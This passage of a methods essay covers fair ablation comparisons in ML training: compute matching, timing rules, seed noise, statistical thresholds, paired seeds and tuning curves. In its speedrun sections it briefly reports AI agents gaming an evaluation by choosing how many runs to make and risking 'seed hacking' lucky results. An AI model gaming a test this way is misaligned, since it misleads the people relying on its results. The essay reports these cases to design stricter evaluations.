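| Same settings on an H200 instead of an H100 | about 0.005 |
| Wider model | 0.004 |
| Fine-tuning the wider model | 0.002 |
| Optimizer tuning | 0.001 |

The best result of the fine-tuning phase, 0.975, came from an H200. SkyPilot does not name the GPU behind the previous best, 0.977. If it was an H100, the old settings would have scored about 0.972 on an H200, and the fine-tuning would have made the model worse. The job file accepted either type of GPU and took whichever was available, so nothing ensured that compared runs used the same type.

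After a few rounds, the agent noticed the difference and began to screen ideas on the H100s and rerun the best two or three on the H200s. This is sensible as long as the old settings also run on an H200. Subtracting 0.005 from every H100 score would avoid the reruns, but it assumes that every variant benefits equally from the extra steps. One result suggests that they don't. Letting the learning rate fall to 3% of its peak sometimes beat stopping at 5% on the H100s, but consistently lost on the H200s. SkyPilot's likely explanation is that longer training benefits from a higher rate near the end. The occasional wins on the H100s may also be noise, and the account gives no repeated runs that would settle the matter.

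The five-minute time limit affected the results even among runs on H100s. The wider model completed about 1,060 steps, against 1,450 for the original, and still did better. An even wider model did worse because it completed too few steps. Halving the batch size helped because it allowed more steps in the same time. These results show what works best in five minutes on that GPU, and some could reverse with an hour of training.

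### Batch sizes that suit the machine

Hardware can also influence a result through the settings researchers choose for it. *Benchmarking Optimizers for Large Language Model Pretraining* (Semenov et al., 2025) ranked Mars and AdEMAMix, two refinements of AdamW, above basic Muon, whereas Wen and colleagues ranked Muon above Mars. The two studies agree on much else, including that training needs some weight decay and a learning rate that falls to a small value, and that Mars improves on plain AdamW.

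Wen and colleagues attribute much of the disagreement to a large difference in batch size. Semenov and colleagues did their most thorough tuning with batches of about 20,000 and 100,000 tokens, apparently on one to eight H100s. Wen and colleagues used at least 400,000 tokens per batch, because smaller batches would have left their 128 TPU chips, roughly equal to 12 H100s, partly idle. Smaller batches give noisier estimates of how to change the weights. Mars and AdEMAMix both reduce that noise, so they should help most when batches are small.

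Semenov and colleagues' findings support only part of this explanation. They too saw basic Muon do poorly with small batches. But D-Muon, a version that applies weight decay to the weight matrices, performed well in every setting they tried, so small batches alone don't make Muon a poor choice. They also found that Mars benefits from large batches. This doesn't contradict Wen and colleagues, since Muon could benefit even more, but batch size may not be the full explanation.

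In their larger experiments, Semenov and colleagues used batches of a million tokens, so small batches cannot explain the remaining disagreement there. Wen and colleagues point to tuning instead. They searched more learning rates and generally settled on values between 0.004 and 0.008 for their 520-million-parameter models. Semenov and colleagues used 0.001 to 0.002, values they carried over from smaller models. Wen and colleagues also tuned a separate learning rate for Muon's embedding layers.

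A direct test would run both optimizers with small and large batches on one machine, tuning the learning rate and weight decay for each combination. Even a small machine can usually handle the large batches by processing each one in pieces and adding up the gradients before updating the weights. This takes longer but gives the same update apart from rounding.

### Which kind of compute to match

Researchers can match steps, tokens, arithmetic operations or time, and each choice answers a different question:

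| Same for every row | Question it answers | What it ignores |
|---|---|---|
| Training steps | Which variant learns more from the same number of weight updates? | Batch size and the cost of each step |
| Training tokens | Which learns more from the same amount of text? | Extra computation per token |
| Arithmetic operations | Which makes better use of the same amount of calculation? | How quickly the chip performs it |
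| Wall-clock time | Which is better by a deadline on this machine and software? | Whether the method or its code deserves the credit |

Whether runs are matched by steps or by tokens matters whenever their batch sizes differ. In Wen and colleagues' sweep, AdamW did worse with a doubled batch, but that run used the same amount of text and so took half as many steps. If the steps had been matched, it would have trained on twice as much text and might well have done better than the run with the smaller batch.

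Zhao and colleagues matched steps and tokens exactly and kept the arithmetic operations per step within 0.13% of the baseline. Even with this strict control, training times can still differ if one variant moves more data through memory or lacks well-optimised code.

Tokens and time can lead to opposite decisions. If an optimizer needs $s$ times less text than AdamW but each step takes a fraction $o$ longer, its speedup in time is

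$$\frac{s}{1+o}$$

Wen and colleagues found a token speedup of 1.1 for their largest models. If each step takes 10% longer, which they give as the upper limit for a good implementation, the speedup in time is 1.1 / 1.1 = 1, so a team with a deadline gains nothing. If each step takes 2% longer, the speedup in time is about 1.08. A team short of training text would value the optimizer equally in both cases.

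Wall-clock time also depends on software. In the NanoGPT speedrun, a public contest, contestants try to train a small language model to a fixed loss in the least time on eight H100s. According to the project's README, reproduced in Ecosyste.ms' *Modded-NanoGPT*, one record fell from 13.1 to 12.0 minutes when a contestant upgraded PyTorch. The upgrade helps anyone who wants a trained model sooner, but the faster time is not evidence about the model's design. If one row of an ablation ran before such an upgrade and another after it, a comparison by time would attribute the 8% reduction from the upgrade to the component being tested.

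The four measures usually take almost no effort to record. If a variant is better on all of them, the choice of measure hardly matters. If it uses fewer tokens but takes more time, the table should show both, because which variant is better depends on which resource the reader lacks.

### Starting and stopping the clock

Even on identical machines, the measured time depends on what is timed. Record 21 of the speedrun reduced the batch size and cut the time by 3.5 seconds, from 2.992 to 2.933 minutes. The organisers then changed the timing rules and timed the same record again. It took 2.997 minutes, so the rule change added 3.8 seconds, more than the new method had saved.

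Two rule changes explain the difference. Under the old rules, the first ten training steps were untimed, and counting them added 0.85 seconds. The organisers also banned a compiler option that made training about 3 seconds faster but required about 25 minutes of untimed preparation. Record 21 is now listed as slower than record 20, but the comparison is unfair because the list has no new time for record 20, which would probably also be slower under the new rules.

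Small timing differences matter more as the records get shorter. METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, counted 77 records up to March 2026, when the record time was 1.43 minutes. A post on a later record, *modded nanoGPT WR* (2026), reports 81.2 seconds, an improvement of 0.6 seconds. Re-timing record 21 moved its result by more than six times that amount. METR also describes an AI agent finding a bug that contestants had missed for months, in which compiled code ignored one of the configuration settings. A table can therefore list a setting correctly even though it had no effect on the run.

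The end of training needs the same scrutiny, because a run that stops early never reaches the final part of its learning-rate schedule. Zhao and colleagues' schedule lowers the learning rate to 10% of its peak by the end of training, but four-fifths of the way through the rate is still at about 19%. A variant that stops there loses a fifth of its steps and also ends at too high a learning rate. If a team has enough compute for only 80,000 of 100,000 steps, it should plan the schedule for 80,000 from the start, preferably for every row of the ablation table.

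Some teams train until the score stops improving, but the time this takes can vary widely between identical runs. In 16 runs of one network with fixed seeds, Pham and colleagues saw the time to convergence range from 2,986 to 7,324 seconds. A table with one run per row could therefore show a speedup of almost two and a half times between two copies of the same variant. The speedrun guards against similar luck by requiring contestants to submit enough runs to show, at a significance level of 0.01, that their average loss meets the target.

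Other teams save the model at several points during training and report the best score, which favours rows with more saved versions. Suppose the scores of saved versions fluctuate independently around the same average, with a standard deviation of 0.5 points. The best of five will be about 0.6 points above the average and the best of twenty about 0.9, so a row with twenty saved versions gains about 0.3 points over a row with five, without any better component. Neighbouring versions resemble each other, so the real advantage is usually smaller. Running more seeds does not remove this bias. Using the same number of saved versions for every row makes the bias more even across rows, and choosing the version on one set of examples and scoring it on another removes the inflation.

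## Measuring run-to-run noise

A gap between two rows is evidence about a component only if it is clearly larger than the differences between seeds. A team can find out how large a gap has to be as follows:

1. Train the baseline several times at full length, changing every random choice that could have turned out differently.
2. Repeat at least one other variant, preferably the one that differs most from the baseline.
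3. Calculate the standard deviation of each set of scores.
4. Turn it into a threshold that allows for the number of runs and the number of rows in the table.
5. If the threshold is larger than the effect the team hopes to find, add runs or pair them on shared seeds.

It is best to fix the threshold before the other rows have scores, since nobody can then adjust it to suit the result.

### What to change between repeats

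Bouthillier and colleagues measured how much each source of randomness contributes to run-to-run noise. They used two image tasks, two language tasks and one task on how protein fragments bind to immune molecules. They kept the hyperparameters fixed, changed one source at a time and trained 200 times for each. The sources were the sample of data, the random distortions of training examples, the initial weights, the order of the examples and dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training.

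The sample of data caused the most variance. The initial weights generally caused less than half as much, about the same as the order of the examples. The researchers then repeated the hyperparameter search 20 times with each of several methods, allowing 200 trials per search. On average, randomness in the search caused as much variance as the initial weights. A team that searches once and then varies only the initial weights therefore misses much of the noise.

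The ideal remedy is a fresh search for every score, but 100 such scores took 1,070 hours of computing. Searching once and then training 100 times with everything else randomised took 21 hours, 51 times less. If the luck of that one shared search accounts for a fraction $q$ of the variance $\sigma^2$, the average of $n$ runs has variance

$$\sigma^2\left(q + \frac{1-q}{n}\right)$$

With $q = 0.1$, even an unlimited number of low-compute runs is no better than ten fully independent ones. In Bouthillier and colleagues' experiments, a large set of low-compute runs was worth between 2 and 100 independent runs, depending on the task. When they changed only the initial weights, the set was worth at most 2.

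How much each source of randomness contributes to the noise varies between systems. *Writing an LLM from scratch, part 32i* (2026) describes seven extra training runs of a language model. Changing the initial weights mattered quite a lot, but the remaining randomness had little effect when the weights stayed the same. Seven runs give only a rough picture, but repeating the training with only the data order changed would have greatly underestimated this model's noise, so it is safer to vary every source of randomness.

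Every row can use the same test examples if the claim is about one fixed benchmark, but if the claim is about new examples, the error estimate must account for the size of the test set. With 76% accuracy on 1,000 examples, the standard error (the standard deviation due to chance) is $\sqrt{0.76 \times 0.24/1000}$, or 1.35 points. Bouthillier and colleagues found that this formula came close to the variation they observed. Testing both variants on the same examples cancels some of this error in the comparison.

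Models that generate text with some randomness add noise at the scoring stage too, as Hochlehnert and colleagues found in mathematics tests. Averaging several scoring passes reduces this noise without retraining.

### Which variants to repeat

The baseline deserves the most repeats because it enters every comparison. If it has $n_1$ runs, the other variant has $n_2$, and both have standard deviation $\sigma$, the standard error of the difference between their averages is

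$$\sigma\sqrt{\frac{1}{n_1}+\frac{1}{n_2}}$$

If the baseline and the variant each have a run-to-run standard deviation of $\sigma = 0.5$ points, one run of each gives a standard error of 0.71 points on their difference. Ten baseline runs and one variant run reduce it to 0.52, but more baseline runs cannot bring it below 0.5 because the variant's own noise remains. Three runs of each reduce it to 0.41, using six runs instead of eleven.

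When $k$ variants are compared with one baseline, the most efficient split gives the baseline about $\sqrt{k}$ times as many runs as each variant. With nine variants and enough compute for 36 runs, that means nine runs for the baseline and three for each variant.

The formula is correct only if both variants are equally noisy, and often they aren't. Coakley and Gundersen (2026), in *Measuring Deep Learning Performance*, ran 186 experiments on image classification and time series forecasting, each with 100 seeds. On the image dataset CIFAR-100, the standard deviation was 0.44 points for a 20-layer network, 1.41 for the same design with 56 layers and 0.49 with 110. A threshold based on the 20-layer network's noise would be far too low for the 56-layer one. If the standard deviations differ, the standard error is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2/n_1 + \sigma_B^2/n_2}$.

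The noise in short trial runs is not a reliable guide to the noise in full ones either. For the 20-layer network on CIFAR-10, the gap between the best and worst of 100 seeds was 11.0 points after 10 passes through the data and 1.2 after 200. For the forecasting model Autoformer, the range of error instead tripled, from 0.088 after one pass to 0.269 after ten.

### How many runs

The number of runs depends on the smallest effect worth detecting, $\delta$. Statisticians usually aim for 80% power, which means an 80% chance that a real effect of that size passes the threshold. If chance alone should exceed the threshold only 5% of the time, the threshold is 1.96 standard errors. To pass it 80% of the time, the true effect must be another 0.84 standard errors larger, or 2.8 in all. With $n$ runs per variant the standard error is $\sigma\sqrt{2/n}$, and solving for $n$ gives

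$$n \approx \frac{16\,\sigma^2}{\delta^2}$$

In the invented example from the beginning, the true effect was 0.5 points, and changing the seed could also move the score by 0.5 points. If the standard deviation across seeds is 0.5 points, the team needs 16 runs of each variant.

The NanoGPT speedrun provides real numbers. *modded nanoGPT WR* reports ten runs of an earlier record at 1,440 steps, with an average loss of 3.27941 and a standard deviation of 0.00145. Ten runs cut to 1,410 steps averaged 3.28316, with a standard deviation of 0.00093. The gap of 0.00375 is about seven times its standard error of 0.00054, so the missing 30 steps clearly matter. Smaller savings are much harder to measure. The table assumes that the loss changes in proportion to the steps and that the team already knows the noise well:

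| Effect, in training steps | Effect on the loss | Runs per variant for 80% power |
|---|---|---|
| 30 | 0.0038 | 2 |
| 10 | 0.0013 | 15 |
| 5 | 0.0006 | 61 |

Halving the effect to be detected quadruples the number of runs needed. A team limited to three runs per variant can use the formula in reverse to find the smallest effect it can reliably detect, which is about $4\sigma/\sqrt{3}$, or 2.3 standard deviations. This figure is optimistic because it treats $\sigma$ as known.

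### The spread is uncertain too

Most teams estimate the standard deviation from the same few runs, and a small sample can easily underestimate it. The multiplier must then be larger than 1.96. Its size depends on the degrees of freedom, which for one set of $n$ runs is $n - 1$. These values assume scores that follow a bell curve:

| Runs used to estimate the spread | 95% range for the true standard deviation, as a multiple of the estimate | Multiplier for a 95% threshold |
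|---|---|---|
| 3 | 0.52 to 6.3 | 4.30 |
| 5 | 0.60 to 2.9 | 2.78 |
| 10 | 0.69 to 1.8 | 2.26 |
| 20 | 0.76 to 1.5 | 2.09 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1.96 |

Suppose a team trains its baseline three times, finds a standard deviation of 0.5 points and trains the other variant once. The standard error of the difference is $0.5\sqrt{1 + 1/3}$, or 0.58 points. With only three baseline runs, the correct multiplier is 4.30, so the threshold is 4.30 × 0.58 = 2.5 points, and the printed gap of 2.0 in the invented example is below it. A multiplier of 1.96 would lower the threshold to 1.1 points, and the gap would wrongly count as larger than noise.

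Repeating several variants improves the estimate of run-to-run noise, even with only a few runs of each. If five variants have three runs each and their spreads look similar, the team can average the five variances. This gives ten degrees of freedom and a multiplier of 2.23 for a 95% confidence interval. The team can also use repeated runs from earlier experiments with the same code, data and training length.

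### Scores that do not follow a bell curve

Coakley and Gundersen tested 122 of their score distributions for normality, and 71 failed (12 of 28 in image classification and 59 of 94 in forecasting). With 100 seeds, the test detects even slight departures from normality. They judged 39 of the departures to be substantial, 37 of them in forecasting.

They also asked whether failures were more common than a coin toss would predict and concluded that only forecasting departs systematically from a bell curve. That benchmark is too lenient. If all 28 image distributions were true bell curves, a test at the 5% level should reject one or two of them, but it rejected 12. The departures for images are real but mostly mild, so the formulas above should work reasonably well for them.

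Rare failures are a more serious problem. In one experiment, the errors of a small forecasting model called NLinear had a standard deviation of 0.0062, and the best and worst were 0.061 apart. If 99 runs were identical and one differed by 0.061, the standard deviation would be 0.0061, so one bad seed probably accounts for nearly all of the spread. A team that trained this model three times would have a 97% chance of missing that seed and would then report much less noise. If one of the three runs used that seed, the variant's average would look much worse.

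It is sensible to report every score and investigate a failed run before averaging it. Deleting the run without saying so would hide a real property of the variant, and a component that makes training fail for even one seed in a hundred has a drawback. A rank test, which uses only the order of the scores, limits the influence of a single extreme run, but it can't reach the 5% level with three runs per variant. There are 20 ways to divide six scores into two groups of three, and two of them separate the groups perfectly, so the smallest possible p-value (the chance of a result at least this extreme if there is no real effect) is 2/20, or 10%. With four runs per variant, it is 2/70, or about 3%.

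### Many rows and lucky runs

A 95% threshold lets through one useless component in twenty. If a table tests ten useless components in independent comparisons, the probability that at least one passes is $1 - 0.95^{10}$, or about 40%. The probability is somewhat lower when all rows share a baseline, but then a baseline that scores low by chance makes every component look better.

The Bonferroni correction divides the 5% significance level by the number of comparisons. With ten rows, each comparison must pass at the 0.5% level, which raises the multiplier on the standard error from 1.96 to 2.81 if the noise is well known. If the noise is estimated from only three runs, the multiplier rises from 4.30 to 14.1, so almost no difference can pass.

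Holm's version is often more lenient and never stricter. It multiplies the smallest p-value by the number of tests, the next smallest by one less than that, and so on. An adjusted value that falls below the previous one is raised to match it. Coakley and Gundersen used this method for their three tests of how common non-bell-shaped results were. The p-values were 0.009 for forecasting, 0.042 for both tasks together and 0.828 for images. After adjustment, the first became 0.027 and stayed significant at the 5% level, but the second became 0.084 and did not.

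Reporting the best of several runs inflates the score, as does picking the best of several checkpoints. If the noise is normally distributed, the best of three runs is on average 0.85 standard deviations above the true mean, the best of five is 1.16 above, and the best of ten is 1.54 above.

Reporting the best of five runs for both variants does not fully solve the problem, because the noisier variant benefits more. If two variants have the same average score but standard deviations of 0.2 and 0.6 points, the second will appear about 0.5 points better.

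The temptation to report a lucky run grows with the number of runs. In Prime Intellect's *Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), coding agents made about 10,000 training runs in search of a faster optimizer. If all of them had used the same recipe, and its loss had a standard deviation of 0.0013, the luckiest run would have had a loss about 0.005 below the average. The speedrun's significance test is meant to prevent this kind of "seed hacking".

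### Counting how often one variant wins

Bouthillier and colleagues propose a test based on how often variant A beats variant B. The researcher trains both many times, matches the runs in pairs and calculates the share of pairs that A wins. Resampling the pairs with replacement gives a 95% range for that share. A counts as better if the lower end of the range is above 0.5, which makes chance an unlikely explanation, and the upper end is above 0.75, which means the advantage could be large enough to matter.

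They recommend 29 pairs, which keeps the chance of missing a true win rate of 0.75 to about 5%. About 20 wins out of 29 (0.69) are enough to pass, because the test requires only that the range extend beyond 0.75. For two bell curves of equal width, a win rate of 0.75 corresponds to a gap of 0.95 standard deviations.

In simulations based on their five tasks, they compared this test with common practice:

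| Method | Declares a winner when there is no real difference | Misses a difference large enough to matter |
|---|---|---|
| One run of each variant | about 10% | about 75% |
| Averages of 50 runs, with a fixed threshold | under 5% | about 90% |
| Share of wins | about 5% | about 30% |

Averages did poorly because Bouthillier and colleagues set the threshold at about two standard deviations, the size of a typical published improvement. With 50 runs per variant, the standard error is 0.2 standard deviations, so a threshold based on it would have been about five times lower. Averaging is fine as long as the threshold shrinks as the number of runs grows.

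Most teams that train language models can't afford 29 runs of each variant, so they will usually have to compare averages of a few runs and accept that they can detect only large effects.

### Pairing runs on shared seeds

If a seed happens to help every variant, training both variants with it removes that luck from the comparison. The difference between two runs with the same seed has variance

$$2\sigma^2(1-\rho)$$

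where $\rho$ is the correlation between the two variants' scores across seeds. It is 0 if a shared seed has no common effect and 1 if it moves both scores by the same amount. The number of pairs needed for 80% power falls to $16\sigma^2(1-\rho)/\delta^2$, so a correlation of 0.8 cuts the runs by a factor of five. (An appendix by Bouthillier and colleagues gives the standard deviation of an unpaired difference as $\sigma_A + \sigma_B$. In fact the variances add, so it is $\sqrt{\sigma_A^2 + \sigma_B^2}$.)

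The researcher estimates the spread of the differences within pairs directly, without calculating the correlation separately. But $n$ pairs have only $n - 1$ degrees of freedom, while two separate groups of $n$ runs have $2n - 2$. With three pairs, this raises the multiplier from 2.78 to 4.30, so pairing lowers the threshold only if the correlation is above about 0.58. With ten pairs, a correlation of 0.14 is enough. Bouthillier and colleagues advise pairing whenever in doubt because it should do no harm. This is good advice for their 29 pairs, but with only three pairs, pairing can raise the threshold.

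The correlation can't be high if even runs with identical seeds differ a lot, as they did in Zhuang and colleagues' image networks. Pairing runs by seed would have barely helped there.

A team can check this by training the baseline twice with each of a few seeds. If runs with the same seed have a standard deviation of $\tau$ and the variants are equally noisy, the correlation is at most about $1 - \tau^2/\sigma^2$. It will be lower if the component changes which seeds give good results.

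### The eight-run rule in the speedrun experiment

Small language models can behave differently from those image networks. Prime Intellect's *Measuring Autonomous AI Research* (August 2026) describes 153 attempts by AI agents at the speedrun's optimizer track, where the task was to train a model with 124 million parameters to a validation loss of 3.28 in as few steps as possible. To claim a record, an agent had to run its recipe on eight fixed seeds and get an average loss below 3.27859.

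Prime Intellect chose the margin so that a recipe would pass by luck alone about once in a thousand claims. This implies a value for the noise. A bell curve exceeds 3.09 standard errors once in a thousand times, so

$$\frac{3.28 - 3.27859}{\sigma/\sqrt{8}} = 3.09 \quad\Rightarrow\quad \sigma \approx 0.0013$$

The ten runs in *modded nanoGPT WR*, from the speedrun's wall-clock track, had a standard deviation of 0.00145. The two values agree well, given that the 95% range for a ten-run estimate of 0.00145 is 0.0010 to 0.0026.

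The number of runs is fixed because models in earlier experiments exploited their freedom to choose it. If someone tests at the 5% level after each of ten equal batches and stops at the first success, a change with no effect passes 19% of the time. Even with a fixed number of runs, the one-in-a-thousand risk applies to each claim, so an agent that submits 50 recipes with a true loss of exactly 3.28 has a 5% chance of a false record.

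The rule also affects the results. The contest accepted the baseline recipe at 3,250 steps, but under Prime Intellect's rule it needed 3,290. If a new method were tested under one rule and the baseline under the other, the comparison would be off by 40 steps.

Prime Intellect gave the agents a noise estimate that was slightly too large. In 62 of about 100 runs, the agents measured the noise themselves, and these runs were concentrated near the top of the results. In 42, they also found that training the same recipe with the same seed gave slightly different losses. This same-seed noise was much smaller than the noise between seeds, so comparing two recipes on a shared seed could reveal differences that an ordinary trial would miss. Several models rebuilt their screening around these shared-seed comparisons.

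Suppose a change truly lowers the loss by 0.001 and the run-to-run standard deviation is 0.0013. Comparing one run of each recipe on different seeds would make the change look harmful 29% of the time. Using the same seed for both runs would reduce this to 5% if the same-seed noise were a third as large and the change helped equally on every seed.

Weaker models abandoned whole families of ideas after a single seed. Stronger ones tried borderline changes on three seeds and used eight only when their estimate of the noise justified it. This saves compute, but the screening scores of the recipes that pass are biased upwards, so the final test needs new seeds. Scores on the eight fixed seeds become biased in the same way if an agent repeatedly tunes its recipe on them.

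### The same seed with different starting weights

Pairing also fails if the shared seed does not produce the same starting weights, which can happen even in layers the ablation does not change. Each time the program creates a weight tensor, it fills it with the next numbers in the seed's random sequence. If a variant lacks one tensor or creates tensors in a different order, later tensors receive different numbers even when their names and shapes match.

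Two versions of a model can start from different weights even when they use the same seed. In *Data-Efficient Language Modeling*, Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) describe a study in which their automated research system, Qiushi Engine, compared a language model with and without the position-related parts of its attention calculation, using the same seed for both. Of the 140 tensors that the two versions shared, 53 had different starting values.

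The experiment was meant to test whether removing those parts changed the benefit of training on compact restatements of a text instead of exact repetitions. The first estimate of this interaction was −0.69. After the system copied the shared weights from one version to the other, the estimate was +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The apparent interaction had depended on the starting weights. The reduced model still performed worse overall, so the conclusion about the removed parts themselves still held.

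Noise affects interactions more than simple differences because an interaction combines four averages. If each average comes from $n$ independent runs, the standard error is $2\sigma/\sqrt{n}$, about 1.4 times that of a simple difference, so detecting an effect of the same size takes twice as many runs per variant.

Yang and colleagues recommend comparing the names, shapes and starting values of all shared tensors, then copying the weights explicitly. Resetting the random generator after building the model also helps, because the data order then doesn't depend on how many random numbers were used to build it. Tensors that exist in only one variant still need random starting values, and the only way to average out the effect of those values is to repeat the comparison with several seeds.

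## Choosing how to tune the variants for a fair comparison

Sharing seeds and copying weights makes two runs start alike, but researchers still have to choose each run's hyperparameters. There are four main ways to do this, and each measures something different about the component. A hypothetical example without noise shows how much the results can differ. Variant X scores 80 with any hyperparameters in the search range, while variant Y scores 84 with a tenth of them and 78 with the rest.

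| Protocol | Question it answers | Better variant in the example | Cost per variant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shared recipe: every variant uses the same hyperparameters | Does the component help as a drop-in change? | X by 2 under nine recipes in ten, Y by 4 under the tenth | One run per seed |
| Per-variant tuning: every variant gets a thorough search | Which variant is best at its best? | Y by 4 | A full search, then repeats of the winner |
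| Equal tuning budgets: every variant gets the same search effort | Which is better for a given effort? | X up to three trials, Y from four | The chosen number of trials |
| Random hyperparameters, drawn from the same ranges for every variant | Which is better across typical settings? | X by 1.4 on average | Often dozens of trials |

All of these answers are correct. A company that will spend weeks searching hyperparameters and then train one large model should pick Y. Someone publishing code that others will run on their own data, mostly without tuning, should probably pick X.

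### Which hyperparameters to tune

Unless all variants share a recipe, the team also has to decide which hyperparameters to search. In Google's terms, it has to sort them into scientific, nuisance and fixed hyperparameters, depending on the question it wants to answer. If the question is whether to use dropout, for example, that choice is scientific and the dropout rate is a nuisance hyperparameter.

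With unlimited compute, a team would tune every hyperparameter. With limited compute, each additional nuisance hyperparameter makes the search more likely to miss the good settings of some variant. Suppose a third of each hyperparameter's range works well, independently of the others. With two hyperparameters, a ninth of the combinations are good, and 20 random trials have a 91% chance of finding at least one. With three, one combination in 27 is good, and the chance falls to 53%.

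Google's tuning guide recommends fixing a hyperparameter when tuning it would be a greater burden than the caveat that the result may not hold at other values. That caveat matters most for hyperparameters whose best value shifts with the component being tested. The guide treats the optimizer's settings, above all the learning rate, as nuisance hyperparameters by default, because they tend to interact most with other changes. Nuisance hyperparameters are those that need to be tuned for each variant to make the comparison fair.

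A component often adds a hyperparameter that the baseline lacks, such as the weight of an extra loss term. If each variant gets 20 trials, the search is then less thorough for the variant with the component. Whether that is unfair depends on the question. For a team with time for only 20 trials, the extra difficulty of tuning is a real drawback of the component. If the question is which variant performs best when well tuned, the variant with the component needs more trials because its search space is larger.

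### The case for a shared recipe

A shared recipe takes the least tuning, and it measures the effect that matters to practitioners who plan to add a component to existing training code and change nothing else. It also leaves little room for favouritism during the experiment, since nobody can tune one variant harder than another.

The choice of recipe may already have favoured one variant. As the optimizer comparisons showed, identical settings can suit one variant and badly hurt another. One safeguard that takes little extra compute is to repeat the comparison under two or three recipes, for instance at half and double the original learning rate. If the component helps under all of them, its gain is unlikely to be an accident of one learning rate. This can still miss a narrow optimum, since three recipes drawn at random would all miss Y's good settings 73% of the time.

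### Does separate tuning remove a confound or add one?

Researchers disagree about whether to retune after changing a component. *Hidden in the Multiplicative Interaction* (2026), which introduces a gating mechanism for models that combine several kinds of data, warns that an ablation can mislead if it removes a component but keeps the original hyperparameters. The paper adds a retuned ablation on a synthetic dataset. Exhaustive ablation and retuning on one of its large real datasets would have taken too much compute.

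The objection to retuning is that the two rows differ in their hyperparameters as well as the component. If the reduced variant scores two points lower with a different learning rate, a sceptic can ask whether removing the component or changing the learning rate caused the drop.

I think the sceptic is right about only some of these differences. If removing the component changes the best learning rate, the new rate is a consequence of the removal, just as a new drug may need a different dose from the old one. A trial that gave both drugs at the old dose would test something else. The difference in hyperparameters is a confound when it comes from something unrelated to the component, such as a longer search, a wider search range or luck.

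A shared recipe leaves a fixed difference between the two tuning shortfalls in the equation from the beginning, and running more seeds doesn't remove it. Tuning each variant separately shrinks both shortfalls, and what remains depends partly on luck. If each search is equally thorough relative to how hard its variant is to tune, separate tuning replaces a bias with some noise, which is usually an improvement, but otherwise it can introduce a different bias.

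A longer search also gives a variant more chances to score well by luck, as does choosing among more saved versions of a model. Even if the hyperparameters have no effect, the best of 20 trials will score about 0.7 standard deviations higher, on average, than the best of five. Retraining each variant's best configuration with new seeds, and reporting only those runs, removes this advantage.

A team can also measure how much of a gain comes from tuning. *What an Autonomous Agent Discovers About Molecular Transformer Design* (2026) used 3,106 training runs to compare four conditions: a fixed default model, the default architecture with tuned hyperparameters, randomly chosen architectures, and an AI agent that could change both architecture and hyperparameters. The gain from the default to the best tuned default measures the effect of tuning, and the further gain to the agent's best model measures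 the effect of architecture. If the three models scored 70, 73 and 74, tuning would account for three of the four points. Many papers could add a tuned default with modest extra compute, though it needs as many trials as the new method received.

### Tuning curves

Even when every variant gets the same tuning budget, the winner can depend on how large that budget is. *Show Your Work* (Dodge, Gururangan, Card and colleagues, 2019) proposed reporting the result for every budget at once, in a graph now known as a tuning curve. The graph plots the expected best validation score against the number of trials.

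The calculation assumes random search, in which every trial draws its hyperparameters independently. If a single trial scores at most $v$ with probability $F(v)$, then all of $n$ trials score at most $v$ with probability

$$P(\text{best of } n \le v) = F(v)^n$$

Variant X always scores 80. For variant Y, all $n$ trials miss the good settings with probability $0.9^n$, so its expected best score is $84 - 6 \times 0.9^n$.

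| Trials | Chance that Y has reached 84 | Expected best score of Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 78.6 |
| 3 | 27% | 79.6 |
| 4 | 34% | 80.1 |
| 7 | 52% | 81.1 |
| 20 | 88% | 83.3 |

Y overtakes X at the fourth trial. With real models, Dodge and colleagues ran 50 random trials each of logistic regression (a simple statistical classifier) and a convolutional neural network to sort film reviews into five grades. Logistic regression had the higher expected accuracy up to about ten trials, and the network was better with more.

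They also plotted the curves against time, by multiplying the number of trials by the average length of a run. In a second experiment, they compared three ways of representing words for a classifier. With a budget of under two hours, simple word vectors did best. Between about six hours and a day, it was better to add features from a pretrained language model and leave that model unchanged. With ten days, it was better to train the language model further too. An earlier paper had recommended leaving it unchanged, which was correct for a medium budget.

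A team that has already done a random search can draw the curve without any more training. Trials chosen by hand or by an adaptive algorithm can't be used this way, because each one depends on the results of earlier trials.

### How many trials a tuning curve needs

In practice nobody knows $F$, so the team has to estimate it from its own $B$ trials. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and call them $v_1, \dots, v_B$. The 2019 estimate of the expected best of $n$ is

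$$\sum_{j=1}^{B}\left[\left(\frac{j}{B}\right)^n - \left(\frac{j-1}{B}\right)^n\right] v_j$$

This is the average maximum when somebody draws $n$ of the scores with replacement. The same trial can then come up twice, which leaves fewer different scores to choose from, and Tang, Lee and colleagues (2020), in *Showing Your Work Doesn't Always Work*, proved that the estimate is too low on average. Their alternative draws without replacement and has no bias:

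$$\sum_{j=n}^{B}\frac{\binom{j-1}{n-1}}{\binom{B}{n}}\, v_j$$

The bias can change which variant looks better. If many teams each ran ten trials of Y, their estimates from the 2019 formula for the best of four would average 79.8, below X's 80, although the true value is 80.1. On average, Y would appear to overtake X at five trials instead of four. Tang and colleagues found a similar reversal in simulations based on real results from two document classifiers, an LSTM and a simpler network. With 25 trials of each, the average 2019 estimate ranked the simpler network first at budgets of 20 to 25 trials, although the LSTM was better at those budgets.

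In *Expected Validation Performance and Estimation of a Random Variable's Maximum* (2021), Dodge and colleagues compared the two estimates with a third and found that the unbiased one varied most from sample to sample.

Both problems matter less than the shortage of trials. Lourie, Cho and He (2023), in *Show Your Work with Confidence*, sampled 25 trials for each of the same document classifiers. The LSTM overtook the simpler network after 20 trials under the 2019 formula and after 13 under the unbiased formula. In another sample of 25, the LSTM never overtook it under either formula.

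The bootstrap, which estimates uncertainty by resampling the observed trials, does not solve this, because the best possible score is usually missing from the sample and resampling cannot produce it. Tang and colleagues found that 95% bootstrap intervals based on 50 trials contained the true value only about 70% of the time at a budget of 20 trials.

Lourie and colleagues instead calculate an upper and a lower limit for the whole function $F$, raise both to the power $n$ and read off the median best score. If the trials are independent and the scores continuous, the resulting bands contain the entire true median curve with exactly the stated probability. They suggest calling the evidence weak if one variant's band excludes the other's estimated curve, fair if both bands do so, and strong if the bands don't overlap, in each case over a substantial part of the graph.

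They prefer the median to the mean because it describes what a single search typically achieves. For example, Y has the higher mean from four trials onward, but a team that runs four trials of Y still has a 66% chance of ending up with a score of 78. Y's median doesn't overtake X's until the seventh trial.

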